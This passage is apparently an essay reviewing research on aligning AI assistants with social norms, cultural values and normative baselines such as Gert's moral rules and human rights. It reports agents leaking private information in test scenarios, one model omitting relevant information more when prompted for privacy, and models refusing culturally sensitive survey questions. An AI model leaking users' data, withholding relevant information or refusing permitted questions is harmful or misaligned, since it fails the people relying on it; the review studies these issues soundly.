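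Even the agreement on leaks may be higher than it would be in ordinary cases. Three language models had screened the pairs, keeping only those where all three found a leak in at least one response and most agreed on which response was better. Annotators also saw instructions to put privacy first, and got a warning if they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking. Their choices are therefore a good example of preferences derived from a standard. They are weaker evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because annotators gave their own view of each disclosure and didn't say what they thought others expected.

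The agents often failed by this standard. In the 200 test scenarios, GPT-5.5 leaked information in 23.3% of its responses, Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41.4%. Telling the agents to consider the relationship between sender and recipient reduced these rates to 14.5%, 22.8% and 30.3%, but Claude Opus 4.7 then left out relevant information more often (16.5%, up from 10.8%). Tamber and colleagues chose scenarios in which models leak, so the rates don't carry over to everyday use. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses with access to the human annotations, but some of those responses were their own.

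Training on the annotations also helped. For one small model, the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19.1% to 32.6% when the judge scoring its training responses was given the annotators' comments on the same scenario. The share reached only 26.1% when the scores came from a reward model trained on the annotations in general. Reasons tied to a particular situation may be more useful than a general score, but the reward model was not trained on the omission labels, which could also explain the gap.

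### Unjust, conflicting and missing norms

Many norms deserve less respect than the one against putting medical notes in a logistics email. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and cites research on how duels and honour killings can become stable. It also describes an experiment in which people sustained an inefficient norm by punishing each other. In an office where only senior men may correct others publicly, an assistant that followed the norm would advise a junior woman to keep quiet.

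When norms conflict, people tend to pick the convenient one. In an experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri, an investor could send money to a second player, who could send some back. If both had started with the same amount, sending money back repaid the favour and reduced inequality, and most second players did so. If the investor had started with twice as much, sending money back repaid the favour but increased inequality, and most kept everything. A user who wants to embarrass a rival can likewise tell the assistant that the company values openness. Following norms therefore doesn't eliminate sycophancy, since the assistant often knows the norms only from what the user says.

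Many norms for AI assistants don't exist yet. Conventions need precedent, and there is little precedent for an adviser that the user and the coworker both consult about the same meeting, since a human secretary rarely works for both sides of a dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society still has to decide what a good assistant is, so for now their proposal is partly a plan for finding a target.

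A system might also find norms that aren't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann in which people who suspect a rule exists read too much into what others do and "discover" a norm that never existed. An assistant that infers office customs from a few chat logs could make this mistake for a whole team.

### When norms change

Norms can change abruptly, as they did for smoking in public. In another experiment, Bicchieri and Xiao told people what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants had said one ought to do, or both, and then asked them to divide money. When the two messages conflicted, only the one about actual behaviour affected how people divided it. So a norm may collapse once people see others breaking it, even if most would still endorse it in a survey. An assistant trained on last year's judgments could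 keep recommending a norm that has since collapsed.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what personal assistants might do to people who live through such changes. They represent the current norms (E), the user's values (V) and the assistant's record of those values (M) as points in a space. In the simplest version, with one user, the changes at each step are:

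change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from the surrounding norms at rate w. Meanwhile, the assistant pulls the user towards its record of their values with strength α, and it updates that record at rate λ. If the norms drift at a constant speed v, the user ends up trailing them by a fixed distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant's influence, α is zero and the lag is v/w. With the simulations' default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. Raising α to 0.5 makes it six times v/w, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to double. In simulations of sudden changes with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, recovery likewise took longest when the assistant had a strong influence and updated slowly. After one extreme shift, strongly influenced users stayed out of step with the norms but kept using their assistants,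 which still agreed with them.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures a pull towards the user's own past values, so the result is mainly a warning about outdated personalisation. An assistant with an outdated picture of the norms would presumably hold people back in a similar way, though these equations don't model that case. The model also assumes that users do better the closer they are to prevailing norms, so someone who resists an unjust norm counts as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance is sometimes morally necessary.

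### Negotiated standards

Defenders of norms can respond to several of these problems by changing how norms are set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate the standards it should meet. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but copyright holders could still veto it because they can reasonably reject a rule that lets others copy their work.

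By the same reasoning, the coworker would have a say in how the office assistant deals with mistakes. The team might agree that it should suggest raising them privately, except at launch checks. If they revisited the rule every few months, the assistant would be less likely to enforce a norm that people had abandoned. An explicit agreement would also settle the assistant's role, at least in that office.

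Negotiation doesn't guarantee fairness, though. Someone has to decide who has a stake, and the senior men who benefited from the old norm may also dominate the talks. Norms that nobody can put into words are also hard to negotiate. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation, where people recognise a mistake but can't state the rule. A team can agree on when to correct a colleague, but probably not on how blunt a sentence can be before it hurts. For that, the assistant has to rely on what it has learned about how people in that part of the world usually talk to each other.

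## The case for cultural patterns

Every AI assistant has learned assumptions about how people usually talk and what they usually value. Advocates of cultural alignment argue that in most systems these assumptions come from the West, and that developers should replace them with evidence about the population a system serves.

Cultural evidence can supply norms that a team never spells out. In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) compared rules of conduct drawn from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with rules that annotators, nearly all of them long-term US residents, had written for similar situations. In one example, a Zhihu user accepts arguing with elders in private but thinks it shameful to point out their mistakes in front of a crowd. An assistant that knew this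 could suggest speaking privately to an older coworker, even if it had never observed the team's meetings. But culture may change the answer less often than one might expect. Of 3,069 matched pairs of rules, 35% agreed, 14% contradicted each other and the rest were unrelated, so comparable rules agreed about 71% of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Zhihu's users, most of them university-educated, only roughly represent China.

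### The Western lean

Researchers often place language models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by their average answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular values. In a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, five GPT models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models, most of them small and open. Two could not be placed because they refused too many questions. The other ten, including four from China, landed in the self-expression half.

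Other surveys give similar results. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used Hofstede's questionnaire and found that most of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, came closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 agreed with much the same countries as GPT-4. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that even regional models for languages such as Hindi and Arabic often learn the language but keep American values.

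The lean also appears within Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Swedes agreed most with the models and Bulgarians least, a gap of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Richer, more educated and less religious people also agreed more. These gaps are small, and the models differed more from one another, with average scores from 0.58 to 0.75. Some of that range may arise because two models tended to choose the middle of the scale. But the gaps ran in much the same direction for nearly every measure of social class.

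A cultural bias in survey answers doesn't prove that anyone gets bad advice, and there is less evidence of harm than of the bias itself. Agarwal and colleagues point to earlier research in which AI suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western styles. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) cites a study of how well GPT-4o reflects societies' values, in which error rates were five times higher for languages with few digital resources than for those with many. These problems affect users whose values differ from the model's default, and other users have little reason to notice them.

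Individualists use the same evidence to argue for personalisation. Advocates of cultural alignment can reply that most users supply too little data for personalisation, whereas giving them a better default for their country only requires guessing where they live.

### Surveys and self-determination

Developers who want to know what a population values have better options than asking paid raters. Even PRISM, a preference dataset with raters from 75 countries, drew more than 40% of them from the United States and Britain. Raters who compare two ordinary answers may also react to style as much as to values.

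The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. It covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, and the two programmes use nationally representative samples, typically of at least 1,200 people per country. Trained interviewers ask standardised, translated questions face to face. AI companies are unlikely to collect anything comparable from raters. But the questions are short and general, and nobody was asked how an assistant should behave.

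Some supporters of cultural alignment care more about who decides than about accuracy. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes that communities align and own their models, sharing a small set of trained weights instead of their raw data. Without needing anyone else's agreement, a community could choose the values of computer-controlled characters that represent it, and its subgroups could choose their own. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process in which members of a community decide through dialogue which qualities a model should be judged on, rather than accepting a researcher's list. So far its developers have tried it with two populations.

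The two arguments can support different choices. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, and cites Indigenous communities that have asked outsiders not to digitise their language and culture at all. A developer who ignored such a request might model the community more accurately but would violate its right to decide.

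National governments don't necessarily solve this problem. Many now support "sovereign" models for their own languages, but *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) warns that these can move authority over language from companies to the state and still neglect dialects and indigenous languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that talk of preserving a culture can hide the exploitation of the people who label the data.

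### Turning a survey into training data

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL, an attempt to make survey answers usable for training. They kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to act or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about matters of fact, such as whether elections are fair, and personal practice, such as attending services. They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.

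For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's answers and demographic details. It then wrote five situations in which such a person might ask an AI for advice. For each situation, it wrote a preferred reply that fitted the person's answers and a rejected reply that took a different stance. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred reply advises against it. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 comparisons in total, though 2,000 people × 41 groups × 5 situations is 410,000.

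The respondents never saw these situations. A language model extrapolated their preferences from what they told an interviewer. The extrapolation seems reasonably faithful. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 comparisons by hand and judged 98% consistent with the survey answers, despite errors such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. For five countries, a simple classifier identified a person's country from the original answers 89% of the time and from the synthetic data 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In the synthetic data, people from the same country also differed from each other about as much as they had in the survey.

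The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. To test these models they used GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that scored 62 societies on nine dimensions, including assertiveness, power distance and gender egalitarianism. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, such as whether to pay equal or merit-based bonuses, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer from 1 to 7. If m is the model's average rating on a dimension and g is the country's GLOBE score, then:

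error = average of |m − g| over the nine dimensions

The table shows the results for India, where the error fell most.

| Training data | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 comparisons from invented Indian personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 comparisons from PLURAL | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All of PLURAL's comparisons for India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The two middle rows give the best support for surveys, because the method and amount of data were the same and only the source differed. The full data reduced the error by only 6.7% and 6.0% on two Qwen models trained for Brazil, but by at least 15.7% in the other countries. Telling the model where the user came from reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%, and even giving it the country's GLOBE scores didn't reliably help.

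However, these figures don't show that each model learned its own country's values. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ by an average of 0.494 points per dimension, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089, or 18% as much. If another country's model lies at this average distance from India's, its error for India is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is still 21% lower than the unmodified model's. So most of India's improvement may come from a shift that all five models share. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would test this. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost variation between countries to the training method, since a method that imitates the preferred replies preserved up to 30% of that variation.

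GLOBE also surveyed middle managers, about 280 per society on average, while PLURAL's training data represent whole populations. Because GLOBE is a different survey, a model can't do well on the test just by memorising its training questions. But if Indian managers and Indian farm workers disagree about hierarchy, a model that represented the country perfectly would score worse than one that answered like a manager.

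### What people consider typical

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 evaluators online in India, Brazil and Japan and showed each of them ten dilemmas with answers from two models. The evaluators chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table gives the estimated chance that they picked the PLURAL model's answer. Community Alignment is the five-country preference dataset that also appeared in the research on sycophancy.

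| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

The Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment were not statistically significant. The dilemmas came from the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the percentages show that people can recognise large differences, but they don't measure how often people would notice one in everyday use.

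The question measures what people believe about their compatriots. Such beliefs can be wrong, as they were for the landlords who underestimated how many others would rent to unmarried couples. A stereotyped answer might even have an advantage, since people recognise stereotypes easily. One evaluator called a suggestion to keep relatives in touch through a WhatsApp group "quintessentially Indian", but may have been praising only its familiarity. The evaluators were also unrepresentative of their countries' populations. Of the 68 in India, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

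The question also doesn't measure whether people want typical advice. The evaluators said which answer fitted their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues left those responses out of the analysis because the sample was too small to estimate a nation's values. That is a fair reason not to generalise from the responses, but they could still have shown whether each evaluator agreed with the answers they found typical. One Japanese evaluator remarked that society stresses harmony and unity, but that they personally care more about individual expression.

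Knowing what people typically value is more useful as information than as a standard. If the user in the coworker case wants to know how people will react to a public correction, they need to know accurately what others value, whether or not they share those values.

### Can cultural alignment be measured?

All of this assumes that a model has cultural values that a test can find. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

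They first checked stability, meaning that trivial changes to a test shouldn't change its result. When they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words, models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Behaviour was also unstable in a simulated hiring task, where models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770) but almost none on preferences about power distance (0.015).

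Khan and colleagues next tested extrapolability, or whether matching a culture on some issues predicts matching it on others. They had the models answer as people from 65 countries, used the answers to group the countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and then regrouped them using fewer. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, but the same was true of the real survey data. The result is therefore a reason to test many dimensions, not evidence that the models are incoherent.

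To test steerability, they prompted models to answer like people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. With an automatically optimised prompt, the ratio was still 1.94, so another country's answers would usually have been a better guide than the model's. Luther and Brown found that naming a culture moved seven of their eight models closer to it. The results are compatible, because a model can move closer to a culture and still be far from it.

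Khan and colleagues also showed that a test's design can create a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, but their questions forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison between 11 countries, and when they removed the option, a ranking reappeared. They conclude that a narrow evaluation can mislead, not that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

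Nguyen and Ahmad quantified the problem. For each model and question, they compared how much the answer varied on repetition with how much the models differed from one another:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompt wordings) / spread between models' average answers

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model–question pairs (42%). For GPT-4o, it exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to that between some countries.

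The "signal" is the difference between models, not between countries. If every model leans the same way, the differences between them are small and the ratio is high, even when the shared lean is easy to see. The 49 pairs therefore seriously weaken claims that one model is more Western than another. They weaken the claim that models in general lean Western less, and Nguyen and Ahmad's own data support that claim. The ratio also comes from a single run, and averaging over many runs and wordings would reduce the noise.

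Refusals are harder to fix. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer a question about national pride. Such questions are the most useful for telling cultures apart, but safety training makes models avoid them. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, so the Chinese and Arabic models might have answered differently in their main languages.

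### Better tests

Researchers can repeat the questions and report the whole distribution of answers. An average of 5 on a ten-point scale could mean that everyone chose 5, or that half chose 1 and half chose 9, and a system aligned with the average would suit the second population badly.

Libovický's experiments show how much a model's measured distance from a country depends on how its answers are collected. On his measure of the difference between average answers, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. A small Mistral model was 0.022 from the United States when it reasoned before answering and he sampled many answers. When he took only its most likely answer, the distance was 0.188, more than twice the distance between Germany and Iran.

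The Mistral model that matched American averages so well did not combine opinions as Americans do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much these links between answers differed from one population to another. The distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, but the model was 1.62 away from Americans. He recommends dozens of samples and several measures.

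Open-ended tests avoid some quirks of multiple choice. PLURAL's dilemmas have no numbered options to reorder, and they show a model's advice rather than its stated values. But another model has to score the answers, and the cover letters in Khan and colleagues' hiring task show that tests of behaviour can be unstable too. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) avoids imposing a survey's categories by asking people in nine countries which parts of their culture matter most, then comparing their replies with what models emphasise when describing those countries. However, describing a culture well is different from giving advice that fits it.

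Nguyen and Ahmad suggest leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 and publishing the uncertainty around a model's position. Khan and colleagues want researchers to register their methods in advance. By these standards, PLURAL's automated test is respectable but incomplete. It averages over 100 dilemmas per dimension, which should cancel out some noise, and it compares the models under one setup. But it uses a single system prompt and only each model's most likely answer, which was the most misleading procedure in Libovický's experiments.

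### Countries and cultures

Even a reliable test could have the wrong target, because most of this research treats countries as cultures, although the Indian evaluators in the PLURAL study together listed 12 languages. Scholars disagree about how much countries matter. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who found that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as powerful cultural units.

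Wightman and colleagues found that country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely people agreed with a model, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including income, education and religion. When they reweighted each country to have the same social mix, the gaps between countries barely shrank, so country isn't just a proxy for wealth or schooling. But country and social characteristics together explained at most 43% of the variation. On the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less for most models. They suspect that the wider set of questions partly captures a country's political climate and media. A developer can therefore make national differences look larger or smaller by choosing different questions.

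The same survey question may also mean different things in different places. Alemán and Woods, whom Wightman and colleagues cite, warn that value scores from the World Values Survey aren't properly comparable outside rich post-industrial democracies. If so, the data are least reliable for the populations that cultural alignment is supposed to help most.

Researchers could instead identify cultures from the data. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies cultural consensus theory, a statistical method that uses patterns of agreement to infer whether people share one set of answers or several. Supporters of self-determination have a further reason to welcome this approach, since a minority may feel no better represented by its national majority than by a company in California. But *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a model can match the average of a group of any size by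 treating its members as one prototype.

### When the typical view is wrong

Agarwal and colleagues didn't filter the survey answers on moral grounds. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains arguments for that position. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do with such values.

Training mostly didn't move their models toward local views on gender. It improved the match on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, but the match on humane orientation got worse, and gender egalitarianism changed little on average. They suggest that gender egalitarianism may have changed little because less egalitarian answers would conflict with the safety norms already in the model. They ask whether training the model to give those answers anyway would count as faithful representation or as reproducing a harmful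 bias.

Defenders of cultural alignment can answer that the existing default isn't neutral either, and that communities have good reason to distrust outsiders who declare their values mistaken. This argument is strong for questions like how to greet an elder or criticise a colleague. It is weaker here because the models' Western lean is partly a position in the moral dispute. Wightman and colleagues note that most models either refuse questions about gender equality and same-sex couples or answer in favour of equal rights, which may explain some of the models' distance from religious respondents. To close that part of the gap, a developer would have to make the model less supportive of equal rights.

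An assistant can describe a typical view without endorsing it. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a job that her family thinks should go to her brother. She probably knows what most people around her believe, and may be asking because she doubts it. If the assistant gives her the average view in her country as advice, it sides with her family.

Even strong supporters of self-determination accept some limits. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* would let communities set their own values, but says that those advocating violence against others should arguably not get a platform. A community that favours violence won't impose this limit on itself, so the justification for the limit has to come from outside the community's values.

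## The case for normative baselines

A normative baseline rules out some conduct no matter what a user, a setting or a culture approves. The main argument for one is that approval at the other three levels can come entirely from people who won't suffer the harm. A user may want to cheat a stranger, the user's sales team may expect it, and most people in the country may think outsiders deserve it. The stranger has no say at any of these levels, so asking more people may not help. Supporters of a baseline then have to explain where it comes from, if not from approval.

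### Gert's common morality

In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, the philosopher Bernard Gert argues that people already share a normative baseline, which he sets out as ten rules. They overlook it because they focus on a few hard questions, such as abortion. Everyone accepts that killing or deceiving someone needs a justification, even if they disagree about which justifications are good enough.

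| Rules against causing harm directly | Rules that prevent harm when people generally follow them |
|---|---|
| Do not kill | Do not deceive |
| Do not cause pain | Keep your promises |
| Do not disable | Do not cheat |
| Do not deprive of freedom | Obey the law |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | Do your duty |

Pain includes mental pain, and duty means what a person's job or role requires. Morality also has ideals, such as relieving pain, which it encourages but doesn't require. Nobody can relieve everyone's pain, but everyone can refrain from killing, since that takes no action. Prohibitions such as the one against killing suit an assistant with millions of users, because it can follow them towards people it knows nothing about.

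In *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) justifies the moral system by asking what rational people would propose if they relied only on beliefs they all share and wanted to agree. Rational people want to avoid death, pain, disability and the loss of freedom or pleasure unless they have a reason not to, so they would forbid people to cause these harms. They would encourage helping but not require it, because a constant obligation to help would leave nobody free to pursue their own projects.

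The rules have exceptions, and Gert tests them in two steps. The first is to describe the act's morally relevant features by answering ten questions. These include which harms the act causes and prevents, what the person harmed wants, whether anyone has a special duty, whether there is a better alternative and whether it is an emergency. The second step is to compare what would happen if everyone knew that morality allowed this kind of act with what would happen if everyone knew that it didn't. Someone who breaks a rule but wouldn't want everyone to know that such acts are allowed is making an exception for themselves.

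Suppose the user in the coworker case wants to tell the coworker that the wrong figure was right. The lie would spare the coworker some embarrassment, though the user could correct the figure tactfully instead. If everyone knew that colleagues could lie about errors to spare feelings, nobody could trust a colleague's reassurance, so the exception isn't justified. But Gert thinks a doctor may withhold a diagnosis, or even lie about it, if the truth would put the patient at serious risk of suicide.

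Silence is different from lying, but on Gert's account, withholding information counts as deception when someone has a duty to disclose it, as doctors do. A colleague may keep quiet about a harmless mistake, but a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose must speak up. Other colleagues might also have to, because Gert recognises a duty for anyone uniquely placed to prevent serious harm with little sacrifice.

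### Human rights

Developers who doubt that all rational people would agree with Gert can look to international law instead. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, describes the 1948 declaration as thirty rights and obligations that all UN member states have endorsed. It adds that the EU AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation and a Council of Europe convention use human-rights law as the benchmark for AI.

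This standard gives a clear answer in the case of the woman whose family thinks her job offer should go to her brother. The declaration gives everyone the right to work and to choose their employment freely, without distinction of sex. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat her neighbours' beliefs as a reason for her to decline, even if a survey showed that most people in her country shared them. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) points out that human-rights treaties and the official comments on them have legal force regardless of any population's preferences.

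However, many people reject parts of the declaration even though their governments endorsed it. Human-rights law was also written mainly to bind states, so it gives little guidance on how frank an assistant should be about a business plan. Applying it to a conversation requires some interpretation, though *UDHRBench* suggests that much of this can be automated. Its automated judge achieved an F1 score of 89.8% against expert annotations, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

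### Principles that different outlooks can share

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for principles that people with different outlooks could all endorse, rather than the one true morality. A religious believer may oppose fraud because God forbids it, a liberal because it takes away the victim's choice, and a merchant because trade depends on trust. All three can accept an assistant that refuses to help with fraud, even if they disagree about why fraud is wrong.

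Gert asks people to set aside beliefs that others don't share, whereas this approach lets them keep those beliefs and looks for conclusions they share. This asks less of people, but they may share few conclusions. A traditionalist and a feminist could both reject fraud and still disagree about the woman's job. A developer could count only "reasonable" outlooks, which might keep equal rights in the floor, but would then have to decide whose outlooks are reasonable.

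### Competence within constraints

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend a normative baseline that doesn't depend on agreement. They argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target for AI, and that an assistant should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem. In their view, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how it may do so, and success at the task can't compensate for breaking these constraints.

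Suppose a user asks for a sales pitch. The scores in this table are invented.

| Response | Competence | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive pitch with a fabricated testimonial | 9 | No |
| Persuasive pitch without it | 7 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0 | Yes |

If training subtracts one point for dishonesty, the fabricated testimonial still scores higher, 8 to 7. A larger penalty would stop this lie, but a sufficiently useful lie would still score highest. If honesty is a constraint instead, the assistant first discards the dishonest response and then picks the most competent of the others. Refusing satisfies every constraint but doesn't help the user, so it is a last resort.

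Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge competence by results, such as whether a business survives or a relationship recovers, instead of by users' ratings. This standard can reward lies that produce good results. For example, patients may take a medicine more reliably if the assistant exaggerates how well it works. Kazeev and Phan see this as the mirror image of sycophancy and make honesty a constraint partly to rule out such lies. Their assistant could never tell the lie that Gert would permit to protect a suicidal patient. Their rule is easier to check, but Gert's is probably closer to how most people judge such cases.

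The baseline is also less rigid than it first appears. Kazeev and Phan call it "non-negotiable", but they consider absolute honesty and lawfulness utopian, since users would abandon an assistant that lectured them about sales pitches. They settle for a standard deliberately higher than that of the surrounding society. The assistant must not assert what it represents as false, but how much spin it tolerates short of that depends partly on what the market will accept.

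### Bribery

Kazeev and Phan use the example of bribery to show how their view differs from cultural alignment. In some places, people treat informal payments and favouritism as ordinary ways to get things done. An assistant trained on local preferences would come under pressure to help users "manage" such payments or get a relative hired. Under the lawfulness constraint, it should refuse, even where the practice is normal.

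Proponents of normative baselines argue that corruption persists partly because people expect it. If every job applicant assumes that the others are paying bribes, an honest applicant expects to lose, so even people who dislike bribery have a reason to pay. An assistant that drafts the bribe offer and explains the customary amount makes paying easier and confirms the expectation, while refusing at least doesn't reinforce it. Most bribery also harms others, such as the better-qualified applicant who doesn't get the job.

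The argument is strong when someone is trying to buy a job but weaker when a nurse demands money from a parent before giving a child urgent treatment. The parent is closer to a victim of extortion than to someone gaining at others' expense. Gert's questions distinguish the two cases, because the parent's payment may prevent a death and is made in an emergency. An impartial person might well want everyone to know that parents may pay in such cases, although another might worry that this would encourage nurses to demand more. Kazeev and Phan's ban on facilitating bribes makes no exception, so their assistant could suggest another hospital or a complaint but could not help with the payment.

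### Mandated omissions and compelled falsehoods

Lawfulness can also conflict with honesty. Kazeev and Phan give the example of the European "right to be forgotten", which can require companies to leave out information about a person. By their definition, a strategically incomplete answer is dishonest, yet they expect developers to comply with the law. They recommend that developers read the law as narrowly as possible and tell users when it has affected an answer. If the law forbids telling users, as gag orders can, they recommend that the developer publish which kinds of legal restriction apply in each country.

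If a law instead requires a false statement, the assistant can first try declining to discuss the topic, which replaces the falsehood with an omission. But some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and then no answer satisfies every constraint. The developer has to obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

The distinction resembles Gert's between lying and staying silent, and developers can check whether an assistant observes it. But an omission can mislead as badly as a lie. If a user asks about a possible business partner and the assistant leaves out an old fraud case, the user may wrongly conclude that the partner is trustworthy, just as if the assistant had vouched for them. Disclosure therefore matters a great deal, and a website notice that few users read is a poor substitute for a warning in the answer.

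### Are aggregated preferences the wrong target?

Kazeev and Phan ran no experiment of their own, and their evidence is most convincing on facts and skills. Raters who lack expertise tend to reward agreement and to mistake fluency, confidence and length for quality. Polling more of them wouldn't show whether a legal argument would hold up in court.

Their evidence about values is less convincing, because much of it measures how common corruption is, not whether people approve of it. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told the World Values Survey that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. In Europe, 68% of people agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone who hates corruption could agree with both statements. In Lebanon, 54% of people had used connections to get a public service,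 but they may have had no other way to get it.

One of the figures does concern approval, with fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon saying that accepting a bribe at work is "never justifiable". But the survey used a ten-point scale, so the rest would include anyone who chose 2, just one step from "never justifiable". In Bicchieri's terms, the corruption data mostly measure what people expect others to do, not what they think others ought to do.

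The figures on children show a similar gap between behaviour and belief. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2–14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. An assistant trained on what adults say would therefore be less accepting of it than one trained on what they do. Kazeev and Phan recognise such gaps, since they want AI to follow people's aspirations instead of their everyday choices. But aspirations are also preferences, which developers could try to collect and aggregate.

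Their better examples are views that people state openly. In many countries, together home to well over two billion adults, the majority rejects homosexuality. More careful questions might not change these answers, so an assistant that faithfully reflected local opinion would sometimes endorse discrimination.

It's less clear that Kazeev and Phan's own floor would prevent this. They allow advice to vary where no external benchmark favours one side and neither side violates the constraints, and they say that values about gender roles have no external benchmark. So an assistant could apparently advise the woman to let her brother have the job, as long as the advice was honest and lawful. Requiring lawfulness may even support discrimination in the 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex relations, although Kazeev and Phan say that the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute.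 To exclude discrimination reliably, the floor needs a rule against harm, such as Gert's, or a right to equal treatment, such as the one in human-rights law.

### Cultural assumptions in the floor

Critics object that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness come from the Western Enlightenment, so a "universal" floor made of them would just be another culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but they argue that its parts differ from ordinary cultural values because checking them doesn't require knowing what a population prefers. Developers can check accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the model's own probability estimates, and lawfulness against how predictably institutions apply rules.

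That answers the worry that the checks merely measure Western opinion, but not the worry about which values should take priority. A test can show that a reassuring answer was false, but not that avoiding the falsehood mattered more than sparing someone's dignity. Kazeev and Phan concede that the commitment to external benchmarks itself depends on a particular tradition.

They also argue that accurate information, honest dealing and predictable rules help people pursue almost any goal, much as income or basic liberties do in John Rawls's theory of justice. Even someone who plans to lie benefits when others are honest. This is a good reason to want honest assistants in general, but it doesn't show that every lie is wrong.

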